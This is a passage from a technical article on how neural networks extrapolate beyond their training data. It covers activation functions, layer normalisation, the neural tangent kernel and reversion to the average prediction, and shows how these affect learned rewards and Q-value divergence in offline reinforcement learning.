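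In one dimension, a ReLU network without biases has one slope for positive x and another for negative x, so it needs a training example on each side to learn both. Xu and colleagues checked the result by solving the kernel regression for 100 randomly rotated training sets with opposite points. The test error was zero up to rounding.

Carefully chosen examples are rare in practice, so the researchers also prove a version of the result for random ones. As the number of examples grows, the predictions converge to the true linear function if the training support contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it. In experiments on linear functions, the errors were much larger when they held one input fixed at 0.1 or allowed some inputs to take only positive values.

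The theorem helps explain why misleading correlations in training data cause errors outside that data. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection that lacks some combinations of features because camels appear only in deserts. The demonstrations with the coffee cup and the laptop also lack some combinations.

Both proofs leave out bias terms, and adding them can change the prediction. A network with biases has an extra input that always equals 1, so no example can be the exact opposite of another. When the training data are two points on y = x, at x = 1 and x = −1, the infinitely wide network without biases correctly predicts 3 at x = 3. With the kernel above, which includes biases, it predicts 2.26. The running example doesn't meet the condition with or without biases, because none of its training inputs are negative.

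### Other activation functions

The function that each unit applies to its input is called its activation function, and replacing ReLU can change what happens far away. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks with 64 hidden units each on x² between −3 and 3. All three fitted the training range almost exactly:

| Activation | Shape of a single unit | Network output far from the data |
|---|---|---|
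| ReLU | Zero on one side, a straight line on the other | Continues the final slope, roughly 6x − 9 on the right |
| Sigmoid | Flat on both sides | Levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |
| GELU | Almost zero on one side, almost a straight line on the other | Grows on both sides, with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93 |

The sigmoid network levelled off well above 9, the true value at the edge of the training range. The heights of its plateaus depend on the units' output weights, so a bounded output can still be far from the last observed value.

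GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but a network usually contains some units that grow to the right and others that grow to the left, so its output can grow in both directions. In the network that Rocha and colleagues measured, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Its output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, compared with a true value of 40,000 at both.

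Of 15 GELU networks with different widths and random starts, 14 had outputs that grew without limit on both sides. In the other, every input weight ended up positive, so the output levelled off on the left. These were small networks with one input, trained on a symmetric function that favours a mix of positive and negative input weights. The results show that GELU doesn't prevent unlimited growth, but not how often large networks with many inputs behave this way.

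Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation resembles the true function. Networks with tanh units, which are S-shaped like sigmoid units, extrapolated tanh functions if the training range was wide enough, but they failed on other functions. Two-layer networks with units that square their input extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones failed because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree.

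Multiplying units together also changes how a network extrapolates. Wu and colleagues prove that a network with N multiplicative stages can extrapolate as a polynomial of degree up to N. A two-stage network recovers a quadratic function exactly from the same kind of 2d examples that let an ordinary ReLU network recover a linear one. This helps a designer who knows the reward is quadratic. If the reward is linear or bounded, a mistaken quadratic term makes the error grow with the square of the distance from the training data.

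Much less theory exists for most activation functions. Holzmüller and Schölpple work out which functions the neural tangent kernel favours for a wide range of activations, but only for inputs all at the same distance from the origin. Their results therefore describe how smooth the learned functions are, but not how they behave as inputs move away from the origin.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about unlimited growth to networks with no normalisation layers and no built-in bound on the numbers they predict, because other networks can settle at a constant.

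## Deep networks that level off: layer normalisation and the average answer

Many modern networks contain layers that rescale their own activations, and one such layer can stop the output from growing far from the data. The version with the clearest theory is layer normalisation. If the m units of a layer compute the values z₁, …, zₘ for some input, layer normalisation replaces each of them with

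z̃ⱼ = (zⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those m values, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If a distant input makes all m values ten times larger, μ and σ grow tenfold too, and the normalised values barely change.

Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, proves that a small change in the values zⱼ changes the normalised values by at most 1/√(σ² + ε) times as much. When the values are 100 times more spread out, this limit is about 100 times lower, so the output flattens. But the function can still change sharply where the m values are almost equal, because σ² is then close to zero and the limit rises to 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common choice ε = 0.00001.

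### The kernel of a normalised network

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with squared error. Averaged over the random starting weights, the prediction of such a network is that of a Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 and the neural tangent kernel Θ:

f̄(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y.

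Here Θ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the kernel matrix for the training inputs, and y lists the training labels.

They prove that, without layer normalisation, some finite dataset makes f̄ grow without limit. The proof covers activation functions for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number (for ReLU, the power is 1). The kernel then grows with the length of x, and so does the prediction, unless the contributions of the training examples cancel exactly. A single example has no other contribution to cancel it. If the only observation is 0.8 at x = 1, the prediction of the infinitely wide ReLU network from the running example eventually rises by about 0.36 per unit of x.

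One layer normalisation anywhere in the network changes this. Ziomek and colleagues prove that Θ(x, x) then never exceeds some constant C, however far x is from the data. Suppose the network in the running example has layer normalisation between its first linear layer and its ReLU units. At infinite width, this divides the kernel by the lengths of the vectors (x, 1) and (x′, 1), which leaves

Θ(x, x′) = 2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ,

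where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Only the angle matters now, and Θ(x, x) is 2π for every x. Fitting the two observations with both kernels gives these predictions:

| Input | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 1.66 | 0.77 |
| x = 5 | 2.53 | 0.73 |
| x = 100 | 43.8 | 0.66 |
| x = −100 | −9.3 | −0.16 |

The vectors (100, 1) and (1000, 1) are about half a degree apart, so the normalised network gives almost the same prediction at x = 100 and x = 1000. The prediction tends to 0.65 on the right and −0.16 on the left. These limits depend on the observations, whereas a Gaussian process with a decaying kernel would return to its prior mean on both sides.

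Layer normalisation doesn't make the limits correct. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit on the left is impossible. If the true reward is the straight line 0.2 + 0.6x, the normalised network is off by about 60 at x = 100, while the one without normalisation is off by 16. Ziomek and colleagues concede that continuing a linear trend is sometimes right, and they don't claim to have solved extrapolation.

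The result extends to smooth activation functions such as GELU, which behave like ReLU for large inputs. It also covers other architectures, including ones with convolutions or attention, if they begin with a linear layer followed directly by layer normalisation. The analysis leaves out the trainable scale and shift that layer normalisation often includes in practice.

### From a bounded kernel to a bounded prediction

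As in the error bound for Gaussian processes, the size of a function's value at x is at most its RKHS norm times √Θ(x, x). The squared norm of f̄ is yᵀΘ⁻¹y, so

|f̄(x)| ≤ √Θ(x, x) · √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y) ≤ √C · √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y) ≤ √(C n / λ_min) · max|y|.

The last step uses the number of examples n and the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the kernel matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero when two training inputs are almost the same. In the running example, C is 2π and λ_min is about 2.24. The middle bound keeps every prediction between −0.90 and 0.90, and the last bound keeps it between −1.89 and 1.89.

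The theorem in the May 2025 preprint instead gives the limit as √(C · max|y| / λ_min) · n, with the largest label under the square root. This cannot be right, because multiplying all labels by 100 multiplies the predictions by 100 but this limit by only 10. With rewards of 20 and 80 in the running example, the formula gives a limit of about 30, although the network fits the reward of 80 exactly. The derivation above corrects the formula, and the average prediction is still bounded.

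The bound can be very loose. If the two observations were only 0.01 apart, with the same rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the middle bound would rise from 0.90 to 10.5. Two nearby examples with noisy scores can therefore make the bound much looser, just as they inflate a Lipschitz constant estimated from slopes. The bound also applies only to the average over random starting weights, so an individual trained network may exceed it.

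A perfect fit to the training data is not enough for such a guarantee. Ziomek and colleagues prove that even with layer normalisation, the outputs can be arbitrarily large across all the choices of weights that minimise the training loss. The m normalised values form a vector of length at most √m, so any particular choice of weights in the later layers gives a bounded output, provided no connection bypasses the normalisation. But the bound depends on those later weights, which can be arbitrarily large. A large enough network could pass through both observations in the running example and then level off at a million.

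The guarantee therefore depends on which of the many functions that fit the training data perfectly gradient descent reaches. Rocha and colleagues similarly distinguish between the functions a ReLU network can represent and the one that training converges to. For normalised networks, the architecture keeps the output bounded, but finding a limit on its size requires an analysis of training, which here assumes infinitely wide networks.

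### Tests on finite networks

Ziomek and colleagues first trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on three functions of one input: a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the data's edge. The outputs of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off, even on the straight line, where continuing the trend would have been correct. The position of the normalisation in the network made little difference.

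A more realistic test used 45,730 examples of protein structures, each described by nine physical and chemical features. The target was a measure of how far the positions of atoms in one structure deviate from those in another. The networks learned from proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and then made predictions for larger ones. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain:

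| Method | Held-out smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Layer normalisation before the first hidden layer only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Layer normalisation before the second hidden layer only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

All five methods did about equally well on proteins like those in the training data, so the ordinary test showed almost nothing of how much they differed on larger proteins. Every network's errors grew with surface area, but they grew fastest for the network without normalisation, which also made more extreme predictions.

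XGBoost normally combines decision trees, whose predictions become constant beyond the last split, so its output is bounded too. Yet it did worst on the larger proteins, so bounded output can't be the only reason the normalised networks did well. Where an output levels off and how smoothly it gets there may also matter.

In a second test, networks estimated people's ages from face photographs. They were trained on four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels (White, Black, Asian and Indian) and tested on the fifth, "Others". With layer normalisation before the first hidden layer only, R² was 0.68 on the four familiar groups and 0.47 on the new one. With normalisation before every hidden layer, it was 0.66 and 0.42. The network without normalisation did about as well on the familiar groups but clearly worse on the new one. All the networks used features from a fixed image model, and in those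 features the new faces may have differed less from the training faces than the change of group suggests.

### Reversion to the average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, had earlier reported a more specific pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises training loss if the network ignores the input:

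c* = argmin_c (1/N) Σ ℓ(c, yᵢ).

With squared error, c* is the average training label, which is 0.5 in the running example. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, c* is the share of each class in the training labels. For a network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, c* is the mean and standard deviation of the training labels. If such a network reverts to c* on unfamiliar inputs, its predicted standard deviation increases there. A network trained with squared error gives no uncertainty estimate, so a user can't tell whether a prediction of 0.5 reflects the input or only the average training label.

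Reverting to this constant is a stronger property than staying bounded. The normalised network in the running example levels off at 0.65 and −0.16, neither of which is the average.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on changed versions of the data. The changes included noise, blur, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by other users. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from training inputs, using features from a separate pretrained network for images. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability with which this classifier correctly identified the test inputs. A score of 0.5 means it couldn't distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means it separated them perfectly.

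Predictions were closer to the constant solution when scores were higher. The trend was fairly consistent across image and text networks, three loss functions, and both artificial and natural changes to the data.

Kang and colleagues point out a weakness in the score. If a test set contains only the training images that share one feature, the classifier can easily recognise the set, so the score is high even though the network probably handles those images well. Comparing distances from the constant solution also requires the test sets to have similar mixes of labels.

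The text result is less convincing than the others. To make the change in the data larger, the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified. Networks are often less confident about inputs they get wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the constant solution.

### Shrinking features

Kang and colleagues attribute the reversion to a signal that weakens as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ(x) by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, which is the same for every input. Training tends to produce weight matrices that respond strongly to a few directions, along which the features of training inputs mostly lie. The features of an input unlike the training data overlap less with those directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller and the next layer receives a weaker signal. After several layers, the biases largely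 determine the output.

The researchers checked the steps of this explanation on rotated handwritten digits and on noisy photographs:

- In the later layers, Wφ(x) became smaller as the rotation or noise increased, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers.
- A smaller share of each feature vector lay along the main directions of the next weight matrix.
- When they set the features in a late layer to zero, so that only the biases affected the output, the result was close to the constant solution.

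The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet. They also appeared in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which uses statistics from many inputs instead of one) and with no normalisation. Reversion to the average therefore doesn't depend on layer normalisation.

The mathematical support is much weaker than these measurements. The theory covers deep ReLU networks that separate two classes, have no biases except possibly in the last layer, and receive inputs of length at most 1. Gradient descent pushes each weight matrix in such a network towards responding to a single direction. Kang and colleagues bound the size of the output for inputs whose features have only a small component ε in that direction. They hypothesise, but don't prove, that strange inputs have such features.

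As printed, the bound also contains a second term that doesn't vanish as the network gets deeper, so even for ε = 0 it doesn't show that the output becomes small. In a separate result, the last bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias approximates the constant solution only if those examples contain the two classes in about the same proportions as the whole training set.

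### Inputs that move predictions away from the average

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs changed in the direction that most increases the network's error. A digit classifier's predictions for such images were further from the constant solution than its predictions for ordinary digits, even though the adversarial images had a higher out-of-distribution score. Their features were also larger. This may be because the changes that most increase the error line up well with the weights.

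The other exception was a network that estimates age from faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant solution, but adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away from it. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

In both exceptions, the unusual inputs contained more of something the network responds to. This is a serious limitation for learned rewards, because a system that maximises a predicted reward searches for inputs that produce a large output. Noise and blur don't result from such a search, so experiments with them probably make reversion look more dependable than it would be under optimisation.

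### A reward that makes abstaining the default

The constant solution depends on the loss and the labels, so a designer can try to choose a loss and labels whose constant solution leads to cautious behaviour. Kang and colleagues tested this with an agent that either names the class of an image or abstains. It receives +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network predicts the reward for each option, and the agent picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

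If a class makes up a share p of the training images, always naming it earns on average

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−4) = 5p − 4.

With ten equally common classes, p is 0.1, so the constant solution is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. An agent whose predictions revert to these values abstains. By the same formula, naming a class on an ordinary image is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 80% sure of it.

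A plain classifier does not default to abstaining, because the correct class always gets a higher reward than abstaining during training. On an unfamiliar image, its predictions may revert to the class frequencies, but it still outputs a class.

The researchers compared the two approaches on four image datasets. They added a third agent that used the changed test data to calibrate its confidence and set the best threshold for abstaining. All three earned similar rewards on ordinary images. As the images became stranger, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the plain classifier, which almost never abstained. That gap was large compared with the one between the reward predictor and the third agent. Kang and colleagues don't present reward prediction as the best method for deciding when to abstain, and they expect specialised methods to do better.

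The cautious default depends on the size of the penalty and on the training data. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.1 instead of 4, the constant solution with ten equally common classes would be +0.01 for each class, and the agent would guess instead of abstaining. With the original penalty, it would also guess if one class made up 90% of the training images, because the constant solution for that class would be +0.5.

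The source of the training examples also matters. In the experiment, the network learned the reward of every option for every image, including the wrong options. Suppose instead that the data recorded only the choices of a skilled person who names the right class 95% of the time. The average recorded reward for naming a class would be 0.95 − 0.05 · 4 = 0.75. A network that reverted to this average would most overestimate the reward for naming a class on the images least like its training data.

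### When outputs grow and when they level off

A ReLU network's output can grow without limit far from the data, but Kang and colleagues saw predictions settle near an average, even in networks without normalisation. An idealised calculation shows how the same network can behave in both ways.

Take n training inputs of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. Random inputs in very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this is a rough model of high-dimensional data. The new input x has length R and is perpendicular to every training input, which makes it different in kind from all of them. For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network without biases, the kernel is 2π between a training input and itself, 1 between two different training inputs, and R between x and any training input. Solving the kernel regression gives

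f̄(x) = R · nȳ / (n + 2π − 1),

where ȳ is the average training label. With 1,000 examples, this is 0.995 · R · ȳ. If x is as long as the training inputs, the prediction is almost exactly the average label, which is the optimal constant solution for squared error. If x is ten times longer, the prediction is ten times the average.

With layer normalisation after the first linear layer, the kernel no longer depends on length, so the prediction stays at 0.995ȳ for every R. The prediction also depends on the number of examples. With only two, labelled 0.2 and 0.8, the prediction for an x of length 1 is 0.14 instead of 0.5.

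Experiments with one input variable and experiments with images can give opposite impressions of how networks extrapolate, largely because they move away from the data in different ways. Going from x = 1 to x = 100 in the running example mainly increases the input's magnitude. Turning a photograph into a sketch changes the kind of input, but its magnitude can't grow much because pixel values are bounded.

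Ziomek and colleagues offer a related explanation for the results of Kang and colleagues. When inputs have very many dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is roughly constant unless the inputs are long, so strange inputs of moderate length get similar predictions. They add that most training inputs are then nearly perpendicular to one another, so a dataset rarely meets the condition they use to prove that predictions grow without limit. But that condition is sufficient for such growth, not necessary. In the calculation above, the training inputs are exactly perpendicular, and without normalisation the prediction still grows in proportion to R.

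The evidence for these behaviours differs in strength:

| Change in the input | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, in the same direction | Approaches a straight line | Stays bounded | Proved for infinitely wide ReLU networks; seen in small trained ones |
| New direction, similar length, many dimensions | Close to the average label | Close to the average label | Proved for the idealised calculation; seen in many trained networks, with exceptions |
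| New direction and much longer | Grows in proportion to length | Close to the average label | Proved for the idealised calculation only |

The calculation assumes a kernel that stays fixed during training, whereas Kang and colleagues' explanation relies on directions that the network learns. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that their explanation is right, and two different mechanisms may lead to the same average.

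The same change in a network's last layer can look different depending on the type of output. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up the input can make a ReLU classifier almost certain of one class. If the features shrink instead, the classifier's probabilities return to the class frequencies. A predicted reward has no upper limit, unlike a probability, so growth in the last layer can keep increasing it.

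## Offline reinforcement learning: what happens when a maximiser uses the extrapolated values

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on recorded experience, which helps when trying out a half-trained policy would be costly or dangerous, as in medicine or driving. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. A common approach fits a Q-function to the records by giving each recorded action the target

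y = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

The reward comes from the data, but the second term is the network's own prediction for the best action in the next state, and that action may not appear in the records. Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Frictional Q-Learning* that giving some records more weight cannot fix this, because no weighting creates data about an action that nobody took. An online agent would try an overrated action, receive a low reward and correct the prediction. Offline, the wrong prediction stays in place and enters the next round of targets.

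### How a maximiser selects errors

Picking the action with the highest predicted value favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction is then about 0.75 on average, even though the errors average zero.

Far from the data, errors are usually larger and share a direction, because they follow from how the method extrapolates. In the running example, let x be an action between 0 and 3, with observed rewards of 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 1. The choice of action then depends on the method:

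| What the policy maximises | Chosen action | Value there |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the observations | 3 | 2.00 |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 3 | 1.66 |
| The same network with layer normalisation | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian process, prior mean 0 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| The same process plus two standard deviations | 2.45 | 2.18 |
| The same process minus two standard deviations | 1 | 0.80 |

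Adding standard deviations to the predicted value treats uncertainty optimistically. This makes sense in Bayesian optimisation, where the next step is to test the chosen input. Offline learning has no such test, so optimism only moves the choice to inputs where the data are least informative.

The pessimistic approach subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the prediction. The standard deviation is zero at x = 1 and grows faster than the prediction to the right of it, so the lower bound is highest at x = 1, the better observation. Any multiple above about 0.42 gives the same choice. The Lipschitz interval with L = 1 behaves similarly, since its upper limit is highest at x = 3 and its lower limit is highest at x = 1.

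Pessimism helps only if the error bars widen with distance from the data. With 21 noiseless observations between 0 and 1, the Gaussian kernel gave a standard deviation of about 0.001 at x = 3, so subtracting two standard deviations there would change almost nothing.

### How the next target compounds them

Suppose every action leads back to the same choice of x between 0 and 3, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Choosing x = 1 forever earns a reward of 0.8 per step, for a total discounted value of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. If rewards cannot exceed 1, no policy can have a value above 10.

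A learner that fits a straight line starts with a value of 2.0 at x = 3. In the next round, both targets rise by 0.9 · 2.0 = 1.8, which shifts the line up without changing its slope and raises the value at x = 3 to 3.8. The value reaches 5.42 in the third round and converges to 20. Extrapolation initially added 1.2 to the reward of 0.8 that the data support, and repeatedly updating the targets increased this excess to 12.

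The error also spreads to actions in the data. The learned value of x = 1 converges to 18.8, although its true value under any policy is at most 0.8 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.8. Comparing the Q-function with its own targets would not reveal the problem, because the line fits both targets exactly.

Kim and Lee note that theoretical bounds on extrapolation error grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how large values can get, and the other how errors add up over time. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes such a bound a hundred times looser.

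### When the values grow without limit

The values in the last example converged because every round raised both targets equally and left the slope unchanged. In practice, values often grow without limit. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu et al., 2023) uses the neural tangent kernel K to explain why.

Let x now stand for a state and action together, and suppose the data contain one transition, from x = 1 to a next state where the policy's choice corresponds to x* = 3. Training pulls the prediction at x up towards a target that contains γ times the prediction at x*. If a step raises the prediction at x by 0.1, it raises the prediction at x* by 0.1 · K(x*, x)/K(x, x). The target moves away faster than the prediction approaches it when

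γ K(x*, x) > K(x, x).

For the infinitely wide ReLU network of the running example, the step raises the prediction at x* by 0.186. With γ = 0.9, the target rises by 0.168, which is more than the 0.1 rise in the prediction at x, so the gap widens and the next step is larger. With layer normalisation, the target rises by 0.075 and the gap narrows. K(x, x) is the same for every x in the normalised network, so K(x*, x) cannot exceed it, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A single transition therefore cannot cause divergence in that network, whatever the discount factor.

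With many transitions, the ratio becomes a matrix. Let X be the recorded inputs and X* the inputs that the policy chooses in the next states. Yue and colleagues show that values diverge if the matrix

A = γ K(X*, X) − K(X, X)

has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. They call the process self-excitation. Their proof assumes that the policy's choices and the kernel, apart from its overall scale, have settled down. They saw this happen in their experiments but cannot fully explain it. They also leave out two common stabilisers, namely slowly updated copies of the network for computing targets and penalties that keep the policy near the data.

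In that setting, the theory predicts that when a two-layer network is trained by plain gradient descent, the inverse of its Q-value will fall linearly until it reaches zero. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to the inverse Q-values from steps 450 to 500 of one training run and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when the network's numbers became undefined.

The policy sustains the divergence by selecting the actions with the highest estimated values. The researchers observed that diverging networks gave their highest values to actions at the border of the allowed range, where a ReLU network's linear growth has extended furthest. Once the policy settles on a border action, every update uses the value of that same action to compute its target.

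### The case for layer normalisation

If unlimited growth causes the trouble, a bounded network is an obvious remedy. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, normalise the last hidden layer of the Q-function and derive

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every state and action, where w contains the weights of the output layer. The derivation treats the normalised activations as a vector of length at most 1. Layer normalisation as usually defined allows a length of √m for m units, so the right-hand side should be √m · ‖w‖. With 256 units, that makes the bound 16 times looser, but it still holds for actions far outside the data.

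Ball and colleagues conclude that Q-values for such actions are unlikely to be much higher than those already seen in the data, and *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) repeats the argument. The bound alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it depends on the weights rather than the recorded values, and training can increase the weights. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues derived from the training labels comes closer to supporting it, but that bound can be loose, and it assumes fixed labels, while Q-learning keeps changing its targets.

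Ball and colleagues also study an easier setting than offline learning. Their agent starts with recorded data but keeps collecting new experience, so it can discover that an overrated action is bad. They chose normalisation because it prevents runaway values without discouraging the agent from trying unfamiliar actions.

Yue and colleagues tested normalisation in the harder, purely offline setting. They used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots, where a score of 100 roughly matches an expert. In its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. Adding layer normalisation to an existing algorithm, Diffusion-QL, raised its average score over six mazes from 29.6 to 80.8. When each training run was scored at its best point, the averages were 75.4 without normalisation and 87.4 with it. Much of the gain therefore came from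 preventing good policies from collapsing later in training.

The gains were also large when data were scarce. With 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, normalisation raised one algorithm's total score from about 50 to 300 and another's from 70 to 228. It made little difference with the full data. Weight decay and dropout, two other common regularisers, did not prevent divergence in the task where the researchers compared them.

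These experiments are strong evidence that layer normalisation prevents runaway values. But a policy depends only on how the actions are ranked, and a bounded function can still have its maximum at the wrong action.

### Bounded values with a maximum at the edge

In the running example, the normalised network's prediction peaks at x = 1.39. If the largest possible action were 1.3, the prediction would still be rising there, so a maximiser would choose 1.3 with either network, even though the normalised network's prediction levels off further out.

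*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in trained Q-functions. The researchers fitted Q-functions to D4RL data using the next action actually recorded, without any maximisation in the targets. They then looked for the actions with the highest predicted values. The table gives the average length of the action vectors as a share of the maximum possible length:

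| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-value actions, no layer normalisation | Highest-value actions, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, smallest maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These Q-functions never used their own maxima as targets, so selection alone moved the actions outwards, without any compounding. Each component of an action can range from −1 to 1, so an average of 0.99 means that nearly all components are at their limits. In the table, layer normalisation hardly changed which actions a maximiser prefers. These actions aren't necessarily bad, because full force is sometimes the best choice.

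In a regression example of this problem, the researchers trained networks on the function y = c · √(x₁² + x₂²), using only inputs inside a circle of radius 0.5 around the origin, and then examined predictions for x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Without layer normalisation, predictions kept rising outside the circle. Layer normalisation reduced the rise, but for c = 1 predictions were still higher outside the circle than inside.

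The paper calls this overestimation, although the true function also keeps rising, from at most 0.5c in the data to 1.41c at the corner of the square. Ball and colleagues had used a similar example with the same true function. Both examples therefore show where a network puts its maximum, not whether its predictions are accurate. This fits the researchers' standard for offline learning. Because the trend outside the data's range cannot be determined from the data, they want predictions there to stay below the highest prediction within the data, even if this means missing a better action.

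### Lowering the values outside the data

The resulting algorithm, PARS, combines two changes to meet this standard. The simpler one multiplies all rewards by a large constant and uses layer normalisation. A new network's outputs start near zero, and training pulls them up towards positive targets at the recorded actions. Predictions for other actions rise too, to the extent that the network treats them as similar to the recorded ones. According to the paper, fitting larger differences in output makes the network learn finer features, so it treats recorded and unrecorded actions as less similar. In the regression example, raising c from 1 to 100 lowered the predictions outside the circle relative to those inside.

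A fixed kernel with a prior mean of 0 could not produce this effect, because multiplying all rewards by 100 would multiply every prediction by 100 and leave the best action unchanged. The benefit must come from features that change during training, or from stopping before the network has fully converged, which the theory of infinitely wide networks leaves out. The researchers measured a change in features in one maze task, where larger rewards made more ReLU units active.

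The method also relies on zero being a low value. If penalties outweigh rewards and the true Q-values are negative, an unfamiliar action with an estimated value near zero looks better than familiar ones. The paper recommends shifting the rewards in such cases until they are positive overall. The starting value therefore acts much like the prior mean of a Gaussian process.

The other change in PARS is to sample impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed limits, and train the Q-function to give them the lowest possible value. This value is c · r_min/(1 − γ), where c is the reward multiplier and r_min the smallest reward. Penalising actions closer to the limits made the policy worse, probably because it also lowered the values of allowed actions.

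An example that far away can change a normalised network's predictions at much closer inputs, because the network hardly distinguishes between distant inputs in the same direction. In the running example, adding an artificial reward of 0 at x = 100 lowers the normalised network's prediction at x = 3 from 0.77 to 0.38 and moves its maximum from 1.39 to exactly 1. The same reward would have no effect on the Gaussian process at x = 3, because its kernel decays to zero over that distance.

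PARS averaged 81.6 over eight AntMaze datasets, compared with 60.6 for the best of ten earlier algorithms. On the two datasets from the largest maze, it scored 66.4 and 51.4, while no earlier algorithm exceeded 22.4 on either. On twelve locomotion datasets, its lead was only 77.3 to 76.3. The researchers tried around ten combinations of settings per task and used 4 or 10 Q-networks together, so the scores aren't due to the two changes alone.

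Another experiment suggests that part of the gain is unrelated to extrapolation. The algorithm IQL never evaluates actions outside the data during training, so penalising impossible actions did little for it. But reward scaling with layer normalisation raised its score from 13.3 to 36.6 on one of the datasets from the largest maze. The researchers suspect that the finer features also improve the value estimates for recorded actions.

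### Keeping the policy where smoothness still helps

Instead of changing the values far away, a designer can stop the policy from going there. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, derive a limit on how far a Q-function can drift from its values in the data. For an input x, let x̂ be the nearest training example and d the distance between them. Then

|Q(x) − Q(x̂)| ≤ C · (√(min(‖x‖, ‖x̂‖) · d) + 2d).

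The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network and targets that stay nearly constant while the network fits them. The paper defines the constant C as the largest single fitted weight, but the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the proof gives the length of the whole weight vector, which can be much larger.

With the corrected constant, C is about 0.43 in the running example. The network's prediction can differ from 0.8 by at most 0.25 at x = 1.1 and by at most 2.4 at x = 3. The actual differences are about 0.04 and 0.86. Close to the data, the square root dominates, so halving the distance reduces the limit by only about 30%.

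Li and colleagues use the result to explain why Q-functions interpolate well but extrapolate badly. But the formula for the bound is the same inside and outside the convex hull. The hull matters only because d, the distance to the nearest example, cannot exceed the hull's width inside it but can grow without limit outside it. A point in a large gap inside the hull can have a looser bound than a point just outside it, which agrees with what Bonnasse-Gahot found for image classifiers. The bound limits only the network's output, so a small d does not prove that the error is small.

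Their algorithm, DOGE, turns distance into a constraint on the policy. Searching a large dataset for the nearest example at every step would be slow, so DOGE trains a second network g(s, a) to predict how far an action is from the recorded actions in that state, on average. The policy then maximises Q subject to

average of g(s, π(s)) ≤ G,

where π(s) is the policy's action and G is the average of g over the recorded data.

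In the running example, the average distance to the two recorded actions is 0.5 anywhere between 0 and 1, and x − 0.5 beyond 1. The limit G is therefore 0.5, and even a policy that maximises the straight line has to choose x = 1. But g averages the distance to all recorded actions, whereas the bound depends on the nearest one. If all recorded actions were at 0 or at 10, the constraint would allow x = 5 as well as x = 0.

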